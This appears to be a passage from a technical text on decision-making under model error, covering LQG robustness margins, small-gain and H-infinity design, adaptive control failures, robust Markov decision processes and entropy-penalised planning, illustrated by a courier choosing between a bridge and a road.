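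One of their methods had some of both advantages. It required the controller to stabilise every model within the estimated error, but not to keep its cost low under the worst of them. When the error was small, the certainty-equivalent controller met this requirement, so the method chose it or one very close to it.

The quadratic loss also helps an agent that keeps learning. The agent must add random variation to its controls, because otherwise it may not be able to learn from its data what the controls do. Over T steps, variation with variance s² adds about Ts² to the total loss and reduces the squared estimation error to about 1/(s²T). With a quadratic loss, that error adds about 1/s² over the whole run. The sum 1/s² + Ts² is smallest when s² = 1/√T, which gives a total shortfall, or regret, proportional to √T. With a linear loss, the regret is proportional to T^(2/3). Ignoring constants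 and logarithms, the regret over a million steps would be 1,000 with a quadratic loss and 10,000 with a linear one. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first observing that this scheme achieves the √T rate.

### Stability margins

A bound in terms of ε requires the designer to know roughly how wrong the model is. Control engineers often ask instead how far the real system can depart from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the control's effect can differ from the assumed one. For the cart with free pushes, it runs from 0.17 to 1.83. The *phase margin* is the angle by which the response to an oscillation can lag behind the one the model predicts. A lag of 180°, or half a cycle, turns every correction into a push in the wrong direction.

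The linear quadratic regulator has large stability margins when the agent observes the full state and acts continuously in time. It stays stable if each control has at least half its assumed effect, with no upper limit, or responds with a lag of up to 60°. *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase*, by Molander and Willems, traces these figures to an inequality that Rudolf Kalman proved. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, by Safonov and Athans (1977), extended the result to systems with several controls and to errors that vary with time or depend on the size of the signal.

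The factor of one half is easy to derive for a single variable. Let x change at the rate ax + u, and let the cost be qx² + u², with a and q positive. The best control is u = −kx with k = a + √(a² + q), which is more than 2a. If the control has m times its assumed effect, x changes at the rate (a − mk)x and shrinks as long as mk exceeds a. Since k is more than 2a, half the assumed effect is always enough. There is no upper limit on m, because a stronger control brings x back faster. In discrete time there is an upper limit, which is 1.83 for the cart, because a cart pushed twice as hard as intended overshoots before the courier can look again.

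These results raised hopes that optimal controllers would be robust in general. But a real controller rarely observes the full state. It has noisy measurements of part of the state and estimates the rest with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the model and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control feeds this estimate to the linear quadratic regulator. This is optimal if the model is right and the noise is Gaussian.

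*Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) recounts how trials of LQG designs in the 1970s disappointed their supporters. In one study, a Trident submarine with an LQG controller unexpectedly surfaced in simulations with moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that engineers would have to use common sense to modify the theoretical design.

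Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that these were not just badly chosen designs. The paper's abstract reads, in full, "There are none." Its counterexample has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

The agent measures only y. The noise w disturbs both x₁ and x₂ and has intensity σ, while the measurement noise has intensity 1. The true effect of the control is m, but the designer assumes that m = 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

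With full observation, the best control is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The loop is then stable whenever mf > 2. Since f is always more than 4, the loop remains stable even if the control has only half its assumed effect, which is consistent with the general result.

With measurements of y alone, the agent uses the same f but applies it to the filter's estimates. The filter corrects both estimates by d times the surprise in each measurement, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Tu (2017) works through the algebra that follows. The estimates bring two more variables into the loop, and its stability depends on a polynomial of degree four. The constant term of that polynomial is

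1 − (m − 1)fd

If this term is negative, some small deviation grows without limit. The loop is therefore unstable once m exceeds 1 + 1/(fd). A similar condition limits how far m can fall below 1. The table gives the exact stable ranges when q and σ are equal.

| q and σ | f and d | Stable range of m, full state observed | Stable range of m, state estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
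| 60 | 10 | above 0.20 | 0.930 to 1.010 |
| 9,996 | 102 | above 0.02 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

In the last row, a control that is 0.02% stronger than the designer assumed makes the system unstable. With full observation, the system would remain stable even if the control were a million times stronger than assumed. The filter causes the difference because it also uses the model, to predict the effect of each push. When a push is stronger than assumed, the prediction is wrong, and the next push depends on a wrong estimate. Large values of f and d magnify the error on each pass around the loop. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often raised these two quantities, by penalising control less or assuming more noise, believing this would make the design less sensitive.

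Some LQG controllers are robust, but Doyle's result shows that optimality doesn't guarantee any particular margin, so engineers have to check each design. They can also trade some optimality for robustness by designing the filter as if the system had extra noise, as Doyle suggested. In this example, if the assumed noise is very strong and enters only where the control does, the margins return almost to those of full observation, but the filter reacts more to measurement errors.

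Mania and colleagues also proved a quadratic bound for LQG control. This is consistent with Doyle's result because the largest model error their theorem allows depends on the system, and it is very small for systems like the one in the last row. Certainty equivalence is therefore efficient once the model is accurate enough, but the theory gives no level of accuracy that is enough for every system.

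### The small-gain theorem and H-infinity design

A designer who wants a guarantee for a given amount of error can use the small-gain theorem, which developed from work by George Zames and Irwin Sandberg in the 1960s. A system's *gain* is the largest factor by which it can magnify the overall size of a signal. By the theorem, if two stable systems feed into each other and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop is stable.

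To apply it, the designer splits the real system into the model and the model's error. For the cart with free pushes, the model predicts x′ = 0 after every push. Everything the model misses is v = (a − â)x + noise, so in reality x′ = v. The signal v becomes the next distance with a gain of 1, and the distance becomes part of the next v with a gain of g = |a − â|. In terms of overall size,

size of x ≤ size of v ≤ g × size of x + size of noise

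which gives size of x ≤ size of noise / (1 − g). The loop is stable if g is less than 1, the same condition as before.

The theorem also covers errors that aren't constant. The slope could change from plank to plank, or depend on the wind or on where the cart was earlier. As long as the part of the drift that the model misses has a gain below 1, the cart stays under control, and the courier doesn't need to know how the error behaves. For g = 0.9, the theorem allows a typical distance of up to ten times the typical gust, whereas a constant error of 0.9 with random gusts gives only 2.3 times. The theorem's limit is higher because it also covers gusts that come at the worst moments.

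The designer has a model and an upper limit ε on the gain of its error. H-infinity design, which Zames introduced to control in 1981, chooses the controller by its worst-case gain. The H-infinity norm of a linear system is its largest gain at any frequency. Zheng, Furieri and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems*, apply the small-gain condition to a system that the agent must learn from data. They estimate a model, bound its error, and require that the model's gain from measurement noise to the control be at most 1/ε. Any controller that meets this requirement stabilises every real system whose model error has a gain below ε. A more uncertain model therefore requires a controller that reacts less strongly to its measurements.

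The condition guarantees stability but not good performance, so Zheng and colleagues choose a controller that meets it and also has a low upper bound on its worst-case cost. They prove that the relative loss is at most proportional to ε, as it is for the robust controller of Dean and colleagues. Their method also requires the system to be stable without control. If it isn't, the gain of the model's error may be infinite, and the designer then can't use the condition to guarantee stability.

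The small-gain condition can also be too cautious, because it uses only the size of the error. Suppose a controller is meant to halve the deviation x at each step, but the model has an error Δ, so that x′ = 0.5x + Δx + noise. The gain from a disturbance to x is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the theorem allows errors up to 0.5 in size. The system is actually stable for any constant Δ between −1.5 and 0.5, so a designer who knows that Δ is negative can use a controller that fails the small-gain condition. In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value, which uses knowledge of where errors occur in the system. It avoids some of the excess caution, especially when several controls have independent errors. In worst-case planning for finite decision processes, the caution needed also depends on what the planner knows about the errors.

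The newer measures also agree with older engineering practice. In *Robust Stability in a Classical and Modern Context*, Halsey shows that the margin from a widely used H-infinity method equals one derived from classical charts and is consistent with the US Air Force's gain and phase requirements.

### Controllers that adapt

The controllers discussed so far use a fixed rule. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, so it appears to correct errors in the model as well as in the state. In the late 1970s, several groups proved that such controllers were stable. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's structure and was uncertain only about its parameters. In particular, the designer had to know how the system's response falls off at high frequencies, where models of physical systems are least reliable.

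Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They had presented earlier versions at conferences since 1980. Their simulated system has an output y that responds to the control u with a time constant of one second. It also has a much faster and well-damped component, with a time constant of about a fifteenth of a second, which the model leaves out. The control is

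u = kᵣr + k_y y

where r is the reference, the level that the output should follow. The controller compares y with the output of an ideal reference model and changes each gain at a rate proportional to the error times the signal that the gain multiplies.

Without the fast component, the loop would be stable for every negative k_y, but with it the loop is unstable when k_y is below about −17. The simulations started with kᵣ = 1.14 and with k_y = −0.65, which is far from that limit.

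When Rohrs and colleagues set the reference to 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, the output and the gains grew until the system became unstable. At 16.1 radians per second, the fast component brings the total lag to 180°, so the correction pushes the output the wrong way, as it would if the controller had the sign of its effect wrong. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second caused no instability. A designer can avoid this problem by keeping such frequencies out of the reference.

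Disturbances caused a problem that is harder to avoid. With a constant reference of 2 and a small oscillation added to the output, the output seemed to settle, but k_y kept drifting until the loop became unstable. The adaptation rule causes this drift because the disturbance appears in both the error and the measured output. Their product therefore has a nonzero average, which the controller keeps adding to the gain. Rohrs and colleagues found this drift at every frequency they tried, and even with a constant disturbance. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability, and halving it makes the drift take four times as long.

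Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, offered a different explanation in a commentary printed after Rohrs and colleagues' paper. A constant reference contains enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. In this system, the output settles at the value of a constant reference whenever kᵣ + k_y = 0.5. The gains 1.14 and −0.65 nearly satisfy this, but so do 17.5 and −17, which are at the edge of instability. Both pairs fit the data about equally well, so even a small disturbance can push the gains along the line from one pair to the other.

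Åström's remedy is a reference that varies enough to determine both gains, at frequencies low enough for the model to be accurate. If the reference doesn't vary enough, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting. Åström compared these measures to the rule "don't fit a model to bad data." Rohrs and colleagues agreed that variation helps but didn't think it solved the problem. The oscillations that had destabilised their system were also varied enough by the usual measure, and even with a varied input, the controller may tolerate very little model error. They recommended adaptive controllers only where a known stable controller could take over.

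Researchers then changed the adaptation rules. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows a series of such modifications after the Rohrs example, followed by wide use in industry and renewed interest from aerospace. One modification, projection, keeps the gains within limits the designer sets in advance. In the simulated system, a limit well above −17 would stop k_y from drifting into the unstable range. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a form of projection makes adaptive control robust to dynamics missing from the model, for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

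Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, writes that a history of unexpected instabilities justifies practitioners' distrust of adaptive control, but argues that explanations and remedies can restore confidence. One lesson is that a model identified under one controller is valid only for a limited range of controllers. For example, a system may look simple under gentle control and show its fast component only when the gains rise. An adaptive controller that makes a large change based on its current model can therefore leave the range where that model is valid. Anderson and Gevers, in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, propose limiting the size of each change to the controller. They also warn that signals can become extremely large before the adaptation converges, so a proof of eventual stability is not enough if the system can break in the meantime.

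### What feedback needs

Feedback corrects model errors less well when observations arrive late. If the courier sees the cart's position one step late, the courier can use the model to predict the current position and push accordingly, but the model's error then affects both the prediction and the push. When pushes carry no penalty and a = 1.2, the delay reduces the largest tolerable error from 1 to 0.64 if the model underestimates the drift, and to 0.57 if it overestimates it. Even with a perfect model, the average squared distance is 2.4 times as large as without the delay, because each gust grows for a step before the courier can respond. Without any observations, the cart is unstable however accurate the model is.

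The agent also needs enough control over the system. If the courier's strongest push moves the cart 5 cm, the courier can't bring back a cart that is more than 25 cm from the centre line, because the slope carries it outwards by more than the courier can push it back. With gusts that move the cart 10 cm, it soon gets that far out, however accurate the model is. Mania and colleagues give an extreme example with two systems in which x changes only when the control moves it. The control has an effect of ε in the first system and none in the second, so the systems differ by only ε, but a controller for the first can't move x in the second.

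Finally, the agent must be able to undo its mistakes. The agents in the simulation lemma also observe the state at every step, yet their losses can grow with the horizon, because the lemma also covers cases such as a bridge that collapses for good. The courier's cart avoids such losses only while it stays on the deck. Suppose there are 30 cm to spare on each side of the centre line, and the gusts follow a normal distribution. With a perfect model and no penalty on pushes, the steady-state formula implies that the cart is beyond that distance 0.27% of the time. With an error of 0.5 in the estimate of a, this rises to 0.94%. The error raises the average squared distance by a third, but it makes the risk of going over the edge about three and a half times as high.

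Feedback helps even less with the courier's original choice between the bridge and the road. If the bridge fails, the courier finds out only after losing 100, and no later action can recover the loss. Correcting the estimate afterward can improve the next day's decision, but today's depends on the estimate the courier has to make before setting out.

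## Planning for the worst model in a set

Since feedback can't undo a failed crossing, the courier may not want to rely on a single estimate of the risk. The courier can instead consider every failure probability that seems possible, work out each policy's lowest value across those probabilities, and choose the policy whose lowest value is highest. The collection of possible models is called an *uncertainty set*, and the rule is called *maximin*.

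Suppose the courier's best estimate is still 0.01, but the set contains every failure probability up to 0.06. At worst, crossing is worth 10 − 110 × 0.06 = 3.4. The road is always worth 5, so the courier takes it. Compared with crossing, the road gains the courier 1.6 a day if the true probability is 0.06 and loses 3.9 a day if it is 0.01.

### The robust Bellman equation

A *robust Markov decision process* applies the maximin rule to decisions that affect later states. It replaces the single transition function P with a set 𝒫 of them, and the agent looks for the policy that achieves

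max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P)

where V(π, P) is the value of policy π when the transitions follow P. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, and the modern theory dates from two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, list applications in medicine, hospital management, production planning and energy systems.

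Theorists often picture the minimum as the move of an imaginary adversary, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst transition probabilities in the set. If the adversary can pick them separately for each state and action, the best guaranteed value satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of min over p of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

Here p ranges over the distributions the set allows after action a in state s. Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting with any guess for v, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess.

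With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of 0 everywhere, the courier's bridge is worth 3.4 in the first round and the road 5, so v becomes 5 in both states. In the second round the bridge is worth 3.4 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.9 and the road 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. Grand-Clément shows that every round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The courier's values approach 50, the value of always taking the road, and come within 1% of it after 44 rounds.

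The worst failure probability is 0.06 in every round because the courier returns to the depot whatever happens. In other problems the worst distribution depends on v, so the algorithm must find it again in each round. For example, suppose a bridge earns 1 a day until it collapses for good, with γ = 0.99 and a set that allows a daily collapse probability of up to 0.01. In the first round the collapse probability doesn't affect the computed value, because v is 0 everywhere. From the second round on, the worst probability is 0.01, and the value converges to the 50.25 found earlier.

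Lobel and Parr's bound has to allow for such a collapse in every problem. Robust planning computes the worst case for the actual problem, so it chooses cautious actions only where errors would do damage.

### Rectangularity and the two bridges

The robust Bellman equation assumes that the adversary can choose the worst case for each action separately. This assumption can rule out good policies.

Suppose there are two bridges. One fails with probability 0.08 and the other never fails, but the courier doesn't know which is which. Crossing the weak bridge is worth 10 − 8.8 = 1.2 and crossing the sound one is worth 10. A planner that takes the worst case for each bridge separately values both at 1.2 and recommends the road. But the courier knows that the bridges can't both be weak. Tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected value of (10 + 1.2)/2 = 5.6 whichever bridge is weak, which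 is better than taking the road.

Committing to one bridge guarantees only 1.2, so the courier needs the coin. If the courier takes the first bridge with probability q, the guaranteed value is the smaller of 10 − 8.8q and 10 − 8.8(1 − q), which is highest at q = ½. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, at least one of the best policies uses no randomness. The guarantee is only an average, however, and the courier still faces a failure probability of 0.04 each day, which would break a limit of 0.02.

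The name *rectangularity* comes from geometry. On a graph whose axes are the failure probabilities of the two bridges, the courier's set is the two points (0.08, 0) and (0, 0.08). Allowing every combination of the two coordinates adds the other corners of the square, including (0.08, 0.08), where both bridges are weak. A set is *(s, a)-rectangular* if it contains every combination of the distributions it allows for each state and action. It is *s-rectangular* if this holds between states but not necessarily between actions in the same state. The courier's set is s-rectangular, so the planner can account for the link between the bridges, but the adversary could still choose a different weak bridge for the day after a failure.

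Whether this is too cautious depends on how the world behaves. Suppose a saboteur weakens exactly one of the bridges:

| When the saboteur picks the bridge | Courier's policy | Guaranteed value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day, after seeing the courier's choice | Always take the road | 50 |
| Every day, before the courier chooses | Toss a coin between the bridges every day | 56 |
| Once, before the first day | Toss a coin on the first day, use that bridge until it fails, then switch for good | 74.4 |

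The last policy is worth 100 if the coin flip selects the sound bridge. If it selects the weak one, the courier earns an average of 1.2 a day until the first failure and 10 a day afterwards, for a total value of 48.8. The policy's average value is therefore 74.4. Memory helps here because the courier learns from a failure which bridge is weak, and that bridge stays weak. If a saboteur could choose the weak bridge again every day, an old failure would not show which bridge is weak today. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the transition probabilities can change at every step after the agent has acted, planning with the smallest (s, a)-rectangular set that contains the original set gives the right answer.

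Memory also stops helping if the set is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The courier's set would then include a model in which both bridges fail with probability 0.04. Each crossing is worth 5.6 in that model, so no policy, with or without memory, can guarantee more than 5.6 a day. Grand-Clément shows that for convex s-rectangular sets, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to randomise.

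Linking the actions is useful even when nobody knows that exactly one bridge is weak. Ho and colleagues study sets with a budget, which limits the *total* error over all actions in a state. Suppose the courier estimates a failure probability of 0.01 for each bridge. If each estimate can be too low by 0.05, crossing is worth 3.4 at worst, and the courier takes the road. If the two errors can add up to at most 0.05, choosing a bridge by coin toss fails with probability at most 0.035. Crossing is then worth at least 6.15, and the courier should toss the coin.

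### Uncertainty shared between states

An unknown quantity can also affect several states at once, and s-rectangular sets cannot represent that link. Suppose the courier makes two trips a day over one bridge, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. The bridge is weak at one of those times, when it fails with probability 0.08, and never fails at the other. Crossing twice is worth 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 whichever time is weak, while taking the road twice is worth 10. A planner that considers the two trips separately values each crossing at 1.2 and takes the road both times.

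A courier following the better plan may stop after a safe morning crossing and plan again for the afternoon alone. The afternoon could still be the weak time, so crossing is worth 1.2 at worst and the courier now prefers the road. A courier who expects to cross twice but then replans like this can guarantee only 6.6, which is worse than never crossing. This figure accounts for a failed morning crossing, after which the courier knows that the afternoon is safe and crosses again. A Bellman equation cannot find the better plan because it works backwards from later decisions, and the plan's second crossing is not the best choice for the afternoon alone.

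Suppose a convex set of models is not s-rectangular, and there are at least two states and two actions. Grand-Clément proves that for some rewards and some discount factor, the best policy then depends on how likely the agent is to start in each state. The robust Bellman equation gives correct values for all possible rewards only if the set is s-rectangular, or becomes so when mixtures of its models are added.

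Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément gives a short proof that uses a map of n cities connected by one-way roads. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is in its home city. The adversary sets the probabilities of taking each road, but the probabilities of arriving in any city must add up to 1. This rule links the cities and limits the average time between visits home to n steps. The agent's value reaches its lowest possible level, 1/(1 − γⁿ), only if there is a tour that visits every city once before returning. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also be a fast way to find out whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known hard problem. Finding the best policy can be NP-hard even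 when the set contains only two models.

There are exceptions. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2023) found that some problems remain tractable when the transition probabilities in all states depend on a few underlying factors. Mannor, Mebel and Xu found the same for sets in which the transition probabilities can differ from their estimates in only a limited number of states. These results need extra assumptions, such as restrictions on the rewards.

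Uncertainty about rewards alone is much easier to handle, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards. Grand-Clément shows that, when the list of possible reward functions is finite, a linear program finds the best policy without assuming rectangularity. The weak morning or afternoon is such a case. A failure lowers the courier's reward by 100 but does not change where the courier is or what happens next, so the failure probability affects only the expected reward for each trip. The planner can therefore compare the two possibilities and find the plan worth 11.2.

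Ho and colleagues' algorithms solve robust planning problems with several common s-rectangular sets orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers. They are often only slightly slower than ordinary value iteration on a problem with a single model. Computing time is therefore rarely a reason to avoid robust planning with these sets.

### The size of the set

A common way to build an uncertainty set is to include every model within some distance of an estimate. If the estimate comes from data, statistics can help set the distance. Suppose the bridge has failed once in 100 crossings. With 95% confidence, its failure probability is below 0.047. At that probability, crossing is worth 4.9, so the courier takes the road. After two failures in 200 crossings, the upper limit drops to 0.031 and crossing is worth at least 6.6, so the courier crosses. The estimated failure probability is 0.01 in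 both cases, but the second estimate rests on more data.

If such a set contains the true model with probability 95%, the chosen policy earns at least its computed worst-case value with probability at least 95%. The probability can be higher because the policy may do well even if the true model is outside the set. The road, for example, is worth 5 whatever the state of the bridge.

The guarantee requires more caution when there are many unknowns. With 100 independent combinations of state and action and a 95% limit for each, the chance that all the limits hold is 0.6%. A simple correction is to use a confidence level of 99.95% for each. One failure in 100 crossings then gives a limit of 0.096, at which crossing is worth −0.5. A rectangular planner also assumes that all 100 probabilities are at their worst limits together, which is extremely unlikely if the estimates are independent. The planner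 may therefore be far more cautious than a 95% guarantee requires.

A confidence region covers only sampling error. It assumes that some model in the class generated the data, and it gives no protection if none did. In the earlier example, one day in ten is windy, and the bridge fails only on windy days, with probability 0.10. After 10,000 crossings, a courier who ignores the wind will have seen about 100 failures and will put the upper limit on the failure probability at about 0.012. Crossing then seems to be worth at least 8.7, which is correct on average but not on windy days. If the climate changes and half the days become windy, the overall failure probability rises to 0.05, far outside the region, and crossing is worth only 4.5 on average. More data from before the change would have shrunk the region and made the courier more confident.

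The courier could use judgement to enlarge the set, but the data don't show how much larger it should be. A set that goes up to 0.10 would cover windy days, but the courier would then never cross. If the courier has thought of wind, adding it to the model is better.

### A penalty instead of a boundary

An uncertainty set treats all the models inside it as equally serious possibilities and ignores everything outside. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed an alternative that builds on earlier work in control theory. The adversary can choose any distribution p over outcomes, but choices far from the agent's model q incur a penalty. The value of an option with payoff u is

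min over p of { E_p[u] + λR(p‖q) }

where R(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the relative entropy, a measure of how different p is from q. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty. A smaller λ means more doubt about the model, because distant alternatives cost the adversary less.

The minimum has a simple form. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, derive it for an agent that doubts its prior over models, and the same algebra works for a single model. At the minimum, a small shift of probability from one outcome to another leaves the total unchanged, so u + λ log(p/q) is the same for every outcome. The worst distribution is therefore proportional to q × exp(−u/λ), which makes bad outcomes more likely than they are under q. Substituting this into the formula gives

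−λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)]

For the courier's model, with a failure probability of 0.01 and λ = 50, this is

−50 log(0.99 × e^(−0.2) + 0.01 × e²) = 6.1

With λ = 40, crossing is worth 4.5. The road's payoff is guaranteed, so it is worth 5 in both cases. The courier therefore crosses at λ = 50 and takes the road at λ = 40, switching at about λ = 42. The value of crossing rises to its ordinary expected value of 8.9 as λ grows without limit, and falls to −100, the worst possible outcome, as λ approaches 0.

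The adversary's choice helps show what a given λ means. At λ = 50, the worst distribution has a failure probability of 0.084. Crossing would be worth only 0.8 under that distribution, but the penalty adds 5.3 because 0.084 is far from 0.01. Relative entropy also measures how fast evidence would accumulate. If the true probability were 0.084, about 28 trips would be enough, on average, to favour it over 0.01 by 20 to 1. At λ = 40, the worst failure probability is 0.136, and 13 trips would be enough. A courier with hundreds of recorded crossings might therefore find λ = 40 too pessimistic, unless the courier worries that the bridge will behave differently in future.

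The right λ also depends on the stakes. Suppose the parcel is fragile, so that a failure loses 1,000, but the bridge fails with probability only 0.001. The ordinary expected value of crossing is 8.99. At λ = 50 the penalised value is −655, because the adversary can lower the payoff by 1,010 by making failure certain, for a penalty of only 50 × log 1,000 = 345. A designer who sets λ for ordinary parcels would get extreme caution with fragile ones.

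An agent that fully trusts its model but dislikes risk can rank its options by exactly the same formula as an agent that doubts its model. The two would then make identical choices, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from a single decision problem.

### Doubt between models and doubt about all of them

Hansen and Sargent distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. *Risk* means the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known. *Ambiguity* means the agent has several models and doesn't know how much weight to give each. *Misspecification* means a model may be wrong in ways the agent can't describe. Plain maximin over a set of models deals with ambiguity, and the entropy penalty for a single model deals with misspecification.

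Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine the two. The agent starts with a set Q of *structured* models, each of which has some scientific or practical justification. A government planning its climate policy, for instance, may have several climate models. The agent also considers *unstructured* models, which have no justification of their own and serve only to test how badly a decision could turn out if every structured model is wrong. The value of an option is

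min over p of { E_p[u] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }

so the penalty depends on the distance from p to the nearest structured model. In practice, the agent computes the entropy-penalised value under each structured model and takes the lowest.

Suppose one engineer puts the bridge's failure probability at 0.01 and another at 0.02. The table shows the value of crossing, which the courier compares with the road's value of 5.

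| Structured models | No doubt about the models as a group (λ infinite) | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 only | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 7.8 | 2.6 |

The courier takes the road instead of the bridge only when unsure both about which engineer is right and about the first engineer's model. A plain maximin planner uses the column with infinite λ. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call such an agent *misspecification neutral*, because it acts as if one of its models were right, even if it knows they are all wrong.

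They derive the rule from axioms about two kinds of preference. The agent has a *mental* preference for one option over another only if it ranks higher under every structured model, after the penalty for misspecification. At λ = 50, the bridge is worth 6.1 and the road 5 under the first engineer's model, while the bridge is worth 2.6 and the road 5 under the second's, so the courier has no mental preference between them. The courier still has to choose, and the *behavioural* preference settles such cases cautiously by comparing each option's lowest value across the models, which favours the road. The paper also covers less cautious ways of combining the structured models, including Bayesian ones.

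One standard axiom, certainty independence, would rule out concern about misspecification. It requires a choice to stay the same when both options move by the same proportion towards the same certain payoff. Plain maximin satisfies it, but the entropy penalty does not. With the 0.01 model and λ = 50, the courier prefers the bridge at the usual payoffs. If all the payoffs double, the bridge is worth −9.5 and the road 10, so the courier prefers the road. Halving the doubled payoffs moves both options halfway towards a certain payoff of 0, and the courier prefers the bridge again. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore adopt a weaker axiom. It is reasonable for an agent that fears its model is wrong to be more cautious when the stakes are higher, since the same error does more damage, but someone then has to choose λ with the stakes in mind.

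The theory is normative, and it doesn't specify the value of λ or which models belong in Q. Both could change as evidence comes in, which is a problem for theories of learning.

### Objections to maximin planning

The most common objection is that maximin is too cautious, because the world is usually not an adversary. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't depend on how the drone flies, so planning only for the worst wind may make the drone perform much worse in all the others. In an example from Grand-Clément with two models, the maximin policies earn 1 in the first model and between 1 and 2 in the second. Another policy earns ½ in the first and 4 in the second. It is never a maximin policy, although its average is much higher if the models are equally likely.

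One partial solution is to use a better set of models, in which budgets and links between actions rule out combinations that nobody believes in, as they did for the two bridges. Another is to keep the set but change what the agent minimises. Savage's minimax-regret rule, from 1951, measures how far each option falls short of the best option under each model, then selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. For failure probabilities between 0 and 0.06, crossing falls short of the road by at most 1.6, while the road falls short of crossing by up to 5. If the courier has to pick one route, it should therefore be the bridge under minimax regret and the road under maximin.

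The choice between the rules depends on how large a loss the agent can withstand, which the mathematics of robust planning does not determine. A courier who would go out of business if average income fell below 5 a day has a good reason to use maximin, but a courier who can get through a bad season gives up a lot of income by using it.

Maximin can also rate two policies equally when one is better. Suppose the highest failure probability in the courier's set is exactly 1/22, the break-even point. The bridge and the road are then both worth 5 at worst, so a maximin planner could pick either, even though the bridge is better at every lower failure probability.

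Abate and colleagues give an example in which every policy has the same worst-case value. An agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step. The first of two actions gets it there with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and the agent never arrives, so every policy has a guaranteed value of 0. But the second action is better whenever ξ is above 0. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.25, for example, always choosing the second action has a value of 4.5, compared with 2.9 for always choosing the first.

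Abate and colleagues propose choosing a maximin policy that is also *best-effort*. A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. In the two examples, this rule selects the bridge and the second action. They prove that such a policy always exists for the s-rectangular sets they study, and they give an algorithm that finds one with little more computation than robust value iteration.

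Best-effort policies improve on an arbitrary choice without weakening the guarantee, but they help only with exact ties. If the courier's set goes up to 0.046 instead of 1/22, the worst value of crossing is 4.94. Taking the road is then the only maximin policy, and the courier gives up as much as 5 a day to avoid a possible loss of 0.06.

A more serious objection is that maximin guarantees nothing if the true model is outside the set. A courier whose set includes failure probabilities only up to 0.04 crosses the bridge with a guaranteed value of 5.6. If the true probability is 0.10, crossing is worth −1. The maximin calculation doesn't show how quickly the guarantee fails as the true probability rises above 0.04.

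The entropy penalty does better here because its guarantee weakens gradually. If the courier uses λ = 50, then by the definition of the minimum, crossing is worth at least 6.1 − 50 × R(p‖q) under any distribution p. For a failure probability of 0.10, the relative entropy is 0.144, so the guarantee is −1.1, close to the true value of −1. The courier can calculate in advance how large an error would make crossing unacceptable.

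Even this guarantee doesn't cover outcomes that the model treats as impossible. If q gives an event probability 0 and p does not, the relative entropy is infinite and the guarantee is empty. The courier's model includes only safe crossings and failures. If the town started confiscating carts on the bridge, neither a larger set of failure probabilities nor a smaller λ would have prepared the courier.

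## Keeping plans within what the data support

Robust planning compares options under many possible models. Many agents instead learn one model from data and search for the plan with the highest predicted value. This search favours plans whose value the model overestimates, and the overestimates are often largest in situations that the data barely cover. Most remedies therefore keep the search close to the data, either by limiting how far ahead the model predicts or by lowering the predicted value of unfamiliar plans.

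### How search selects errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all really worth 0, using a model whose estimates have independent errors from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5. The planner picks that plan and gets 0. With 10 plans the highest estimate averages about 1.5, and with 10,000 about 3.9. Comparing more plans therefore increases the overestimate, even though the model is no worse.

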